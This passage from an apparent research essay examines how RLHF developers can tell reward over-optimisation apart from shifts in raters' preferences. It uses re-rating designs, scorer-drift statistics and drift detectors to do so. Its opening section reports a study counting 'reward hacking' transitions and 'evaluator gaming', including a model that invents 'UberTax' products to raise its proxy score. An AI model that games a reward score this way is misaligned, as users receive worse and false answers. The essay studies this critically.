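One study diagnoses training failures from this kind of record. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, analysed saved checkpoints of small language models, about the size of GPT-2, trained in several ways. Two larger models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, acted as judges and rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana compared the answers to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, which gave 1,920 transitions. The category of each transition depends on whether the proxy score and the Anthropic judge's score went up or down:

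| Category | Proxy score | Judge's score | Transitions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Up | Up | 100 | 5.2% |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | 127 | 6.6% |
| Optimisation collapse | Down | Down | 99 | 5.2% |
| Proxy under-alignment | Down | Up | 122 | 6.4% |
| Conservative stagnation | Unchanged | Unchanged | 748 | 39.0% |
| Mixed or ambiguous | Only one of the two scores changed | | 724 | 37.7% |

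In 3.9% of transitions, the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions, which Abahana calls evaluator gaming. These transitions can also belong to one of the categories above.

Reward hacking was most common in an aggressive reinforcement learning run with no KL penalty, at 37 of 256 transitions (14.5%). Runs with a penalty had rates from 0.8% to 9.4%, and the highest of those rates came from the run with the heaviest penalty. Subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from its score reduced the rate in the aggressive setting to about 11%, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

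Some individual cases are convincing examples of reward hacking. When asked about tax software, one model first named real products. A later checkpoint recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which raised the proxy score but lowered the judges' ratings from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. Such cases often didn't show up in averages over all prompts. In 3 of 12 training settings, some individual prompts counted as reward hacking even though no checkpoint did on average.

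The overall rates are harder to interpret because the four categories in which both scores moved are nearly equally common, roughly as expected if the two scores moved independently. Even in the aggressive run, the counts were 26, 37, 27 and 30, in the order of the table. Many of the transitions labelled as reward hacking may therefore be noise in one score or the other.

The labels also assume that the judges stay fixed. Suppose an answer improves from 6 to 7 by the original judge's standard while its proxy score rises. This change is labeled stable alignment. But if the company behind the judge has meanwhile released a version that scores everything two points lower, the new answer gets a 5 and the same change is labeled reward hacking. The classification attributes the whole change in the judge's score to a change in outputs.

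The judges' scores seem to have been unsteady even within this study. It included reference models trained by direct preference optimisation or only on example answers. In four of the eight transitions between their checkpoints, the average proxy score did not change, while the two judges' averages moved in opposite directions. The answers were probably identical, so each judge probably gave the same text different scores. Abahana took only one score per answer from each judge, so random variation could explain the differences even if neither judge's version changed. The paper acknowledges that a stronger causal claim would need "fixed judge configurations".

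Scores can change a lot between versions of a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. A newer Qwen model scored them about 0.3 standard deviations higher than its predecessor. GPT-5.5 scored them lower than GPT-5.4 did, by 0.45 standard deviations on a reference set of 48 proposals and by 0.73 on a wider pool. A newer Gemma model gave weak proposals lower scores than the old one did but gave strong proposals higher scores.

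These results confirm that the effect of changing a judge can depend on what it is judging, so a shift measured on old outputs may not apply to new ones. Model judges have an advantage over people here because a developer who keeps the old judge's weights can have both versions score both sets of outputs and fill all four cells.

Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that companies face the same ambiguity when they monitor their products with a judge model they don't control, because a falling score may mean a worse product or a changed judge. Li proposes having the judge keep re-scoring a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. Changes in the product can't affect those answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method is less sensitive to judge changes confined to certain topics, and its reference labels go out of date if human standards change.

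### Two worlds that differ only on rare inputs

Old human labels can sometimes provide indirect evidence about the missing cell. If a few spring outputs already ended with suggestions, the comparisons that included them are some evidence of what the spring raters thought of suggestions, though a developer would need enough such comparisons to draw a conclusion.

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies a learner that could be in either of two worlds. The worlds differ only on a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs, where the better answer in one world is the worse answer in the other. On these inputs, raters choose a given answer with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the other. On all other inputs, they choose each answer with probability $\tfrac12$ in both worlds, so their choices don't help the learner tell which world it is in.

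Let $\gamma$ be the loss from using the policy that suits the wrong world. After $n$ queries, any learner's expected loss in the less favourable world is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2 \text{ for small } \varepsilon.$$

Only a fraction $\alpha$ of the queries is informative, and each of those provides little information if the raters' lean $\varepsilon$ is slight. The number of queries needed therefore scales as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$. It doubles if the relevant inputs become half as common, and roughly quadruples if the raters' lean is half as strong.

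For example, suppose the worlds differ on 1% of inputs and raters split 60 to 40 on them, so $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. No learner can be sure of bringing its expected loss below 1% of $\gamma$ with fewer than about 4,000 queries. If something flags the relevant inputs, a simple majority vote over

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

labels is enough to keep the loss below $\eta$. For the same 1% target, that is about 230 labels.

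The flag helps because it excludes the inputs on which raters choose at random. In a majority vote over all inputs, the raters' 10-point lean on 1% of them would become an overall lean of a tenth of a point, and the same formula would require about 2.3 million labels. Finding 230 relevant inputs still requires examining about 23,000, though only the 230 need labels. If the flag catches only half of the relevant inputs, the number to examine doubles.

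The proofs work only if the labels differ between the two worlds, as they do in the description above. In Gaikwad's wording, raters lean towards the better answer in one world and towards the worse answer in the other. But which answer is better also reverses between the worlds, so taken literally, this wording would make the labels identical, and no number of queries could separate the worlds. The two histories of the follow-up suggestions have this more serious problem, because they produce the same ratings in all three observable cells.

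Developers looking back at the spring also have a fixed supply of labels, because they can't ask the spring raters for more. Suppose 1% of their old comparisons set an answer with a suggestion against one without, and the raters' preference was as slight as in the example. The developers would then need an archive of about 23,000 comparisons to determine what the spring raters thought of suggestions. An archive of 1,000 would contain about ten relevant ones. Searching for those ten would keep the developers from being misled by the other 990, but ten would still be too few.

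## What does re-rating old outputs show?

The most direct way to test whether preferences have changed is to have today's raters rate the spring outputs. Educational testers have used this method for years, and their experience shows that the results can easily mislead.

### How testers check their scorers

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) repeats some questions in different years to see whether students are improving. People score the written answers, so a rise in marks could mean better answers or more lenient scorers. To check, NAEP requires trend scoring, in which current scorers mark a sample of answers from an earlier assessment. In 2000, for example, scorers re-marked students' 1996 answers to science questions. If the old answers get about the same marks both times, scoring standards probably haven't changed, and a rise in the new students' marks probably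 reflects better answers.

This works only if the scoring procedure stays the same. The National Center for Education Statistics reports that agreement between scorers of the NAEP writing test differed significantly between 2002 and 2007, mainly because the procedure had changed. In 2002, scorers often discussed difficult answers in pairs or groups, whereas in 2007 they all worked alone. NAEP also keeps notes on how scorers handled unusual answers, so that later trainers can apply the scoring guide in the same way.

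With these precautions, scorers can be quite stable. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises a 2019 study in which essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's scaled score was less than one point. But exam scorers follow a guide and train on it, so their stability is weak evidence that people who are free to choose whichever answer they like would be stable too.

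### When the choice of answers looks like drift

Testers rarely re-mark every old answer, and the sample they choose can create an apparent change. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, show this with an extreme example. Scorers give each answer a mark of 1 or 2, and the second mark has nothing to do with the first. Whatever an answer got the first time, it has an even chance of getting a 1 or a 2 the second time. The scorers behave in the same way in all three cases below, and only the choice of 100 old answers differs:

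| Old answers with a 1 | Old answers with a 2 | Average first mark | Average second mark | Scorers seem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Stable |
| 10 | 90 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
| 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

(The printed table seems to have the labels for the two occasions the wrong way round, because its title and argument fit only this reading.)

Both apparent changes are highly significant by an ordinary test, but they are examples of regression to the mean. Some answers got a 2 because they were good and others because they were lucky, and the lucky ones tend to get lower marks when re-rated. A sample with too many 2s therefore makes scorers seem to have become stricter.

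Agreement statistics have the same problem. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example in which 80% of the original answers have a mark of 1 and the rest a 0. A second scorer repeats 90% of the 1s and 60% of the 0s on both occasions. If the re-marked sample also has 80% 1s, the two marks agree 84% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is 0.50. If the sample has 90% 1s, agreement rises to 87% but kappa falls to 0.41. A tester could conclude that agreement had improved or worsened, depending on the statistic, even though the scorers had not changed.

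Donoghue, McClellan and Hess had already shown in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) that exact agreement and the usual comparison of averages can mislead in this way. They add that the problem also arises when one of the scorers is a machine, so it applies to language models used as judges.

The correction uses second marks from the first occasion. Testers often collect these anyway, and according to NCES, a second scorer marks between 5% and 25% of NAEP answers during the same assessment. For every first mark $k$, let $\bar{x}_k$ be the average second mark that answers with that first mark got at the time, and let $\bar{y}_k$ be the average mark that such answers get today. The change in scoring is then

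$$\sum_k w_k\,(\bar{y}_k - \bar{x}_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of all the original answers that got the mark $k$. In the example with 1s and 2s, every $\bar{x}_k$ and $\bar{y}_k$ is 1.5, so the estimated change is zero for all three samples.

Donoghue and Sgammato tested this approach on simulated scorers in 78,750 different conditions. When scoring had not changed, their best version wrongly reported a change about 2% of the time, however they chose the sample. It detected real changes 79% of the time on average. The usual test gave far too many false alarms unless the sample had the same mix of marks as the original answers. Testers sometimes have good reasons to use a different mix. For example, NAEP chooses half of its sample to have equal numbers of each mark, because a proportional sample would contain too few answers with a rare mark to show whether scorers are misapplying the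 guide to it.

### Re-rating preference pairs

For preference labels, an old pair of outputs corresponds to the old answer, and the rater's choice corresponds to the mark. Today's raters see the same prompt, outputs, instructions and interface as the original raters, but not the earlier choice.

Suppose the developers of the long-winded assistant have 1,000 comparisons from the spring, and the longer answer won 700 of them. A second group of raters judged the same pairs that spring and also chose the longer answer 700 times, but disagreed with the first group on 320 pairs, 160 in each direction. The second group therefore chose the longer answer in 540 of the 700 pairs where the first group had chosen it (77%) and in 160 of the other 300 (53%).

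In the autumn, the developers send today's raters a sample of pairs chosen so that the longer answer had won half of them under the old labels. Even if nobody's preferences have changed, today's raters will choose the longer answer about 65% of the time, the average of 77% and 53%. The 15-point increase would then come from the unusual sample, though it would look as if raters had become much fonder of long answers.

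A random sample of the archive would avoid this error, because the longer answer should then win 70% of the time on both occasions. But today's raters would still contradict 32% of the old labels, and without the second set of spring judgements, the developers would not know that this rate was normal. The normal rate also depends on how the developers cleaned the archive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, tests its models only on pairs with a strong preference, because people repeated their weaker preferences less reliably. Fewer choices would flip in an archive filtered like this.

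Exams, unlike preferences, have a scoring guide. A scorer who departs from it is wrong, so testers retrain scorers whose marks no longer match the old ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends something similar for preference data, listing "annotator drift" among the common errors and suggesting calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies. Calibration makes sense if raters have become careless or have misunderstood the instructions. But if the raters' preferences are the target, training them to reproduce last year's choices would hide the change that the developers are looking for.

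### Old outputs beside better ones

Speech researchers have probably come closest to re-rating old machine outputs on a large scale. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, collected recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech systems entered in competitions between 2008 and 2020, plus some natural speech. They asked 304 listeners to rate the quality of the recordings from 1 to 5 and compared the new ratings with the original ones.

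Listeners still ranked the systems in much the same way. Within each competition, the systems' old and new average scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. The scores changed more, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 points. But the new listeners were native Japanese speakers judging English recordings, and they heard the old systems alongside many others, so this change does not show that people's standards had shifted over the years.

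The other recordings in a test can have a large effect on a recording's score. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had people rate speech systems from a 2013 competition together with modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) deliberately varied the range of quality. When listeners heard only the best 11 of the 187 sources, one system scored 1.28 points lower than it had in the full set. Listeners tend to use the whole scale, so the worst recording in a very good set can get a low score. The new listeners were native English speakers, unlike the original ones, which may account for some of the difference. But the largest drops were among the lowest-ranked systems in each set, as we would expect if listeners were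 using the whole scale.

If developers mix the assistant's spring outputs with much better outputs from the autumn, the spring outputs may get lower ratings even though nobody's preferences have changed. Keeping the same mix in both rating rounds avoids the problem. Pairwise comparisons should be less affected, because raters judge each output against the other one in the pair. Chen looked for a short-term effect of this kind in Chatbot Arena votes and found that voters who had just seen a stronger model were no more likely to call the next two answers bad. That result concerns only the previous comparison, so it does not rule out a slower effect from a long session of better answers.

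### Crossing checkpoints with weeks

Re-rating one set of old outputs shows whether raters have changed. To find out whether training has also made the outputs worse, developers need to vary the amount of optimisation and the date of the judgement separately.

Developers can do this by saving several checkpoints, from lightly to heavily trained, from one training run against the same reward model. Each checkpoint answers the same prompts once, and the developers save the answers. Raters judge all the saved answers in the same week, then judge them again in later weeks. Developers can then compare checkpoints within a week to see how ratings change with optimisation, and compare one checkpoint's ratings across weeks to see how they change with the date when the outputs stay the same.

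Suppose both a lightly trained and a heavily trained version of the assistant existed in April. The table shows invented average ratings for three possible histories:

| What happened | Light, April | Heavy, April | Light, October | Heavy, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation against a fixed proxy | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Raters tired of long answers | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Raters became stricter about everything | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

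The October ratings are the same in the first two histories, and heavy training looks harmful in both. Comparing checkpoints on those ratings alone can't show whether the reward model was wrong from the start or has only become out of date. The April ratings can, because the heavy version was already worse in April if the cause was over-optimisation, but better then if tastes have changed. In the third history, both versions lose 0.8 points and the heavy one stays ahead, so the developers have no reason to go back to the light one.

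The summary measure is the gap between the heavy and light versions in October minus the gap in April. It is zero in the first and third histories and −1.4 in the second. A nonzero value means that the raters' view of heavy training has changed, not just their general strictness.

All four cells are observable here only because both versions already existed in April, so the design works best for developers who start before the ratings fall.

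The Arena votes on unchanged models resemble the frozen half of this design. Chen found that 17 of the 18 frozen models with the most votes received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, with an average rise of 1.40 percentage points a month. A company that tracked only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse. For each model, Chen then estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that change from the model's results. The average rise fell to 0.19 points a month, so most of the change was common to all the models.

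Developers could apply the same correction by adding unrelated reference outputs to every week's batch. A change that also affects the reference outputs probably has little to do with the assistant. Chen points out that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference than frozen models, because they also hold the task constant.

Raters should compare the checkpoints with each other directly. Comparing each one with some other model, then inferring from Bradley-Terry scores which checkpoint people prefer, would tend to understate the difference between them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Arena votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as those scores predict. Two versions of a model have much in common, so people judge them on the few things that differ.

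### Choosing the raters

In any one week, the same people should judge every checkpoint. Some raters are harsher than others, and *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) warns that the final ranking can depend on which raters judge which outputs. If one group judged the light version and another the heavy one, the developers could mistake a difference between the groups for an effect of training.

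Choosing between returning and new raters is harder when the ratings are weeks apart. Returning raters let developers follow the same people, but they may remember the pairs, and labelling may change their preferences. Lambert lists the effect of repeated labelling on raters' own preferences as an open question. New raters avoid these problems but may differ from the earlier ones. Developers can use both a returning panel and a fresh group recruited the same way each time. If only the panel's choices change, the labelling work may be the cause, whereas a change only in the fresh groups' choices probably means that developers are recruiting different people.

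The basic design can't show whether the assistant has changed its own raters' preferences, but adding raters who have not used it helps to test this. If users have come to prefer long answers because the assistant writes them, non-users should still choose as users did before. However, people who choose to use an assistant may have had different tastes all along, so it is better to recruit non-users and randomly assign half of them to use it for some months, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trials of relationship-seeking chatbots.

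Finding people who are new to the rating task is not enough. In Chen's data, the later people first voted on Arena, the more harshly they judged the same frozen models from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 percentage points per month. Arena can't have changed them before they voted there, but other chatbots might have. Ratings from people who have never used the developers' own assistant can reveal that assistant's influence, but not that of chatbots in general.

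Judges with more time or expertise can test whether ordinary raters are missing errors, because they can read the source texts, check the facts and run the code. If ordinary raters prefer the heavily trained version and careful judges find it no more accurate, training has probably produced more convincing mistakes. But experts may have different tastes, so a disagreement about length or tone doesn't mean anyone was misled. Developers can limit this problem by asking experts to look for errors instead of choosing the answer they like. They can also give a random half of the ordinary raters more time, which lets those raters take more care without bringing in people with different tastes.

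With these groups added, the possible causes predict different results:

| Cause | Light and heavy versions in the same week | Saved outputs in later weeks | People who have not used the assistant | Careful judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation against a fixed proxy | Heavy version loses every week | Choices flip only as often as in an ordinary retest | Agree with users | Agree with ordinary raters |
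| Preferences change for outside reasons | The gap changes between weeks, and the order may reverse | Choices change in a consistent direction | Change as users do | Change as ordinary raters do |
| The assistant changes its users' preferences | The gap changes between weeks among users | Choices change among users | Do not change | Agree with ordinary raters if they have used it as much |
| Raters miss errors | Heavy version wins, or loses less than it should | No change until raters learn of the errors | Miss the errors too | Rate the heavy version lower |
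| Raters become stricter about everything | The order stays the same | Ratings fall but choices do not change | Become stricter too, unless using the assistant caused it | Become stricter too |

The table covers only cases with a single cause. If a reward model overvalues length and raters are also tiring of long answers, the heavy version will lose in April and by more in October. The crossed design can still measure both effects, because the April gap shows how large the problem was at the start and the change in the gap shows how much was added later.

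### How many pairs the test needs

People often contradict their own earlier choices, so detecting a change in preferences takes many pairs. Suppose 32% of choices flip on an ordinary retest, as in the small study with 68% retest agreement, and the developers want to detect a rise to 37%. They have raters judge one random group of pairs again after a few days and another after six months.

With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, each group needs about

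$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

pairs, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two flip rates. For 0.32 and 0.37, this is 7.85 × 0.4507 / 0.0025, or about 1,400 pairs in each group. A rise to 42% would need only about 360, and a rise to 34% about 8,700.

It would take quite a large change in preferences to raise the flip rate by five percentage points. If a rater has an 80% chance of choosing one answer both times, the two choices will differ 32% of the time. If the preference reverses between ratings, so that the rater has an 80% chance of choosing the other answer, the choices will differ 68% of the time. Each reversal therefore adds only 36 points to the chance of a flip, so an overall rise of 5 points means that preferences have reversed on about one pair in seven.

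Developers who suspect a particular change need fewer pairs. If all the reversals in this example were from the longer answer to the shorter one, the longer answer's share of wins would fall from 70% to about 62%. Detecting that fall takes about 500 pairs in each group. Counting flips takes more pairs because most flips are noise, but it can detect changes in opposite directions that would cancel out in the overall share.

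Using the published flip rate of 32% would save money, but it is too uncertain to replace a group of short retests. If the rate were known exactly, about 700 pairs judged after six months would be enough. But the study behind it was small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 43%. A developer who found that 37% of choices had flipped after six months could not tell from this baseline whether anything had changed.

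These numbers also hold only if every judgement is independent. If each rater judges 20 pairs, and whether one choice flips has a correlation of 0.05 with whether another choice by the same rater does, developers need nearly twice as many pairs, about 2,800 in each group. Events in a particular week can also affect all the raters at once. In Chen's analysis of Arena votes, allowing for such effects more than doubled the uncertainty in the trend, from 0.07 to 0.18 points a month. Developers should therefore spread each round of re-rating over several weeks, because adding pairs within a single week would not reduce this error.

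### What re-rating misses

Re-rating can't measure preferences for features that the saved outputs lack, such as the suggested follow-up questions. The more the policy has changed since the developers saved the outputs, the more of its current behaviour the test leaves out.

An old answer can also get a lower rating because the facts have changed, even if raters value accuracy as much as before. For example, an answer that correctly named a country's prime minister in April may be wrong by October. Developers can remove questions whose answers change over time or tell raters the date of the answer, though adding an instruction also changes the rating conditions. Fixed prompts make the comparison fair, but after a year they may no longer resemble what users ask.

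Re-rating also can't separate a change in taste from new knowledge, such as learning that confident answers are often wrong. Careful judges help only if they already knew in April what the ordinary raters learned later. If the assistant had already changed its users' preferences before the first round of ratings, both rounds will reflect the change, and only ratings from non-users can reveal it.

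### Whether anyone has done it

A search of research preprints found no laboratory that has had later raters re-judge its old preference pairs to check whether preferences had changed, and no public dataset of such judgements. Companies may have done this privately. Several published projects are similar but answer different questions.

*RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model, rather than people, to relabel two well-known sets of human preferences, one about helpfulness and harmlessness and the other about summaries. The researchers trained the reward model on all the original labels, then reversed the labels that conflicted most with its predictions, 25% of the first set and 20% of the second. Models trained on the corrected labels performed better, which suggests that many of the original labels were errors. But the reward model learned preferences only from the old labels, so it can't show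 what people would choose today.

*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) used new raters to repeat part of a 2020 study in which raters had ranked three explanations of a fact-check by how well they covered the important points. The new rankings, for 40 claims, broadly matched the old ones. This is mild evidence that comparisons stay stable over four years, but the sample was small, and whether an explanation covers the main points is less a matter of taste than whether it is too long.

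Cost may be one reason for the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating every judgement would be too expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeated items would be useful, and leave open how small it could be. Chen suggests a more ambitious experiment in which people would use stronger or weaker AI systems on similar tasks, then judge the same saved pairs of answers, both straight away and after a delay. For each pair, they would say which answer they preferred and, separately, whether each was acceptable. This would show whether using better AI makes people stricter, and whether it also changes which answer they choose.

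## Can preference labels show which kind of change occurred?

Developers may not have saved the old outputs that re-rating requires, or may not want to pay for new judgements of them. But many keep collecting comparisons as they train, so by autumn they have spring raters' choices between spring outputs and autumn raters' choices between autumn outputs. Statistical methods for comparing the two sets of choices can sometimes show what has changed without re-rating.

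### Real and virtual drift

These methods come from research on data streams, in which a prediction model keeps receiving new cases. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) defines two kinds of change. Virtual drift is a change in $p(x)$, how often each input $x$ occurs, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ for a given input, stays the same. Real drift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. A spam filter faces virtual drift if its users start receiving more messages in Spanish, and real drift if they start marking as spam newsletters they used to welcome.

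In preference data, $x$ is a prompt with two outputs and $y$ is the rater's choice. Harder optimisation changes which outputs raters see, so it produces virtual drift if the target is stable. A change in preferences alters the choice between the same two outputs, which is real drift. This mapping is an inference from the definitions, and the original tests of the drift detectors described below did not use preference data.

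*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) supports the first half of the mapping by analysing over-optimisation as a change in the reward model's inputs. It estimates how well a reward model would fit comparisons of the new policy's outputs by giving more weight to old comparisons that the new policy would be more likely to produce. The full formula for the weights also contains the probability that raters prefer one output to the other, once for each policy. These two probabilities cancel only because the method assumes they are equal, which means assuming no real drift.

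Virtual drift alone is no sign of over-optimisation, since successful training changes the outputs too, and so do new kinds of prompt.

### Why a less accurate reward model fits either cause

Either kind of drift can make the spring reward model worse at predicting raters' choices by autumn, so the drop alone does not show that preferences have changed.

Ackermann and colleagues show this for virtual drift in a small artificial task, where the policy picks points on a plane and a fixed formula serves as the target. The reward model was accurate on pairs of points from the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as training moved the policy elsewhere. The policy's score on the target improved at first, then got worse.

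*Moral Change or Noise?* reports the opposite case. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and models trained on some participants' earlier answers became less accurate over time. Apart from a few repeated cases, the researchers drew the patients' characteristics at random in the same way in every session, so the mix of comparisons stayed the same. The participants whose answers became harder to predict must therefore have been answering similar questions differently, whether because they changed their minds or because they were tired. The researchers selected this group because its answers were unstable, so the result shows how real drift affects accuracy but not how common drift is.

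In real preference data, several things usually change together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines reward models that became less accurate on datasets other than the one they were trained on. The datasets differed in prompts, response style and source, and labelling rules, so the researchers could not attribute the drop in accuracy to any one of these.

A reward model's accuracy can also stay steady while preferences change. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes the connection between a model's errors and drift as loose. If raters come to like length more in coding answers and less in poems, a reward model that always favours the longer answer may be right as often as before.

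The result also depends on which learning algorithm's errors the developers monitor. Iovine and colleagues found that, on one simulated stream, a detector called DDM ranked first of three when it tracked one algorithm's errors and last when it tracked another's.

### Measuring both changes at once

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) proposes a monitor that measures the two kinds of drift separately, without using a prediction model's errors. A companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026), gives the theory. The method would apply to preference data as follows.

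The monitor keeps two windows of labelled comparisons, one from a reference period and one of the most recent data, and pools equal numbers from each. For each comparison, $X$ is the prompt and the two outputs, $Y$ is the rater's choice, and $Z$ is the window the comparison came from.

It then trains two classifiers, called discriminators, to predict $Z$. The first uses only $X$. If it predicts $Z$ well, the prompts or outputs have changed. The second uses both $X$ and $Y$. If it predicts $Z$ better than the first, raters now choose differently between similar outputs, because their choices contain information about the date that $X$ does not.

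The method relies on an identity from information theory:

$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is how much we learn about the window from the comparison and the choice together. On the right, $I(Z;X)$ is how much we learn from the comparison alone, and $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ is how much the choice adds once we know the comparison. With two windows of equal size, the uncertainty about $Z$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, so no term can be larger than that.

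The monitor estimates the terms by testing the discriminators on comparisons that were not used to train them. A discriminator's loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the correct window. If the first discriminator's loss is $L_1$ and the second's is $L_2$, then $I(Z;X)$ is about $\ln 2 - L_1$ and $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ is about $L_1 - L_2$.

Suppose that the longer answer's share of wins falls from 70% in the spring to 55% in the autumn, and that in some pairs the longer answer is longer only because of padding. The table gives two invented explanations for the fall, with the values that perfect discriminators would find:

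| | Spring | Autumn, if outputs changed | Autumn, if preferences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a padded answer | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Longer answer wins, without padding | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Longer answer wins, with padding | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Longer answer wins overall | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| $I(Z;X)$ | | 0.063 | 0 |
| $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ | | 0 | 0.014 |

If the outputs changed, a padded pair is four times as common in autumn, so the first discriminator gives it an 80% chance of being from autumn. The rater's choice adds no information, because raters judge padded pairs as they did before. If preferences changed, the first discriminator does no better than chance. But when the rater preferred the shorter answer in a pair without padding, the second discriminator gives that pair a 62% chance of being from autumn.

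The value of 0.014 is small because a single noisy choice is weak evidence of when it was made. Oda proves that when labels contain no noise and the inputs stay the same, $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ equals $\ln 2$ times the share of inputs whose label has changed. If raters were perfectly consistent and reversed their choice on 15% of pairs, the value would be 0.104, more than seven times as large. Preference change is therefore probably harder to detect than a change in labels that people agree on.

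### How the monitor performed

The monitor reports real drift when $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ is above a threshold and clearly larger than its statistical error. It reports virtual drift when only $I(Z;X)$ is above its threshold. Oda tested it in 40 simulated runs of 20,000 cases each. Twenty runs had real drift, ten from each of two standard tests, SEA and STAGGER. Ten had only virtual drift, and ten had no change. Every change happened halfway through the run.

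Most of the older detectors in the comparison, including ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley, raise an alarm when a prediction model starts making more mistakes. The usual response is to retrain the model, so Oda counted their alarms as diagnoses of real drift. D3 monitors only inputs, so Oda counted its alarms as diagnoses of virtual drift. The closest competing method is from *WATCH* (2025) and is also meant to distinguish a change in labels from an extreme change in inputs.

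| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Correct type | Delay, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oda's monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500–1,650 |
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 50% | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 50% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | 100% of real drifts | 50% | 1,000 |
| WATCH | 20% | 60% on SEA | 100% | 34–5,506 |

These are good results, but zero errors in 40 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Oda also designed the benchmark and wrote the version of WATCH used in it. WATCH detected large changes much faster, finding the STAGGER changes within 34 to 51 cases.

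Gradual changes, which we might expect in people's tastes, may also be harder to detect than abrupt ones. Iovine and colleagues compared ten older detectors on 16 datasets and found that the detectors generally did worse on gradual drift.

A second experiment tested whether knowing the type of drift leads to better decisions. One strategy was to retrain the prediction model after every alarm, using 2,000 labels each time. Another was to retrain only when the monitor signaled real drift. The two did equally well on real drift, raising accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% on SEA and from 60.4% to 86.2% on STAGGER. On virtual drift, the first strategy used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, while the second did not retrain the model and used no labels.

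Those 2,000 labels were wasted because the old model was still accurate on the new inputs. A reward model under heavy optimisation may not be, because training steers the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. A report of virtual drift would suggest that the raters' old choices still hold, but the reward model might still badly need labels for the new outputs.

### When old and new outputs barely overlap

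The monitor has a third verdict, "incomparable". If the two windows have almost no inputs in common, the first discriminator can identify the window nearly every time, which leaves the second with almost nothing to add. Since the two terms cannot add up to more than $\ln 2$,

$$I(Z;Y \mid X) \le \ln 2 - I(Z;X).$$

Oda proves that $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ is exactly zero if people label the same inputs the same way in both periods, however much the mix of inputs has changed. But if the inputs from the two periods don't overlap, it is zero even when every rater has changed their mind, because no kind of output has labels from both periods. A low value is then no evidence that preferences are stable.

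The monitor therefore reports "incomparable" when $I(Z;X)$ is above 90% of $\ln 2$, or about 0.624. Oda chose this limit by judgement, and the benchmark results were the same with limits of 80% and 95%. But none of the simulated changes came near the limit, so the benchmark did not test the "incomparable" result.

Heavy optimisation tends to produce exactly this situation. In the earlier example of plain, detailed and padded answers, suppose that the reference window contains random pairs of answers from before training and the recent window contains pairs from the trained policy:

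| Penalty weight β | $I(Z;X)$ | Largest possible $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

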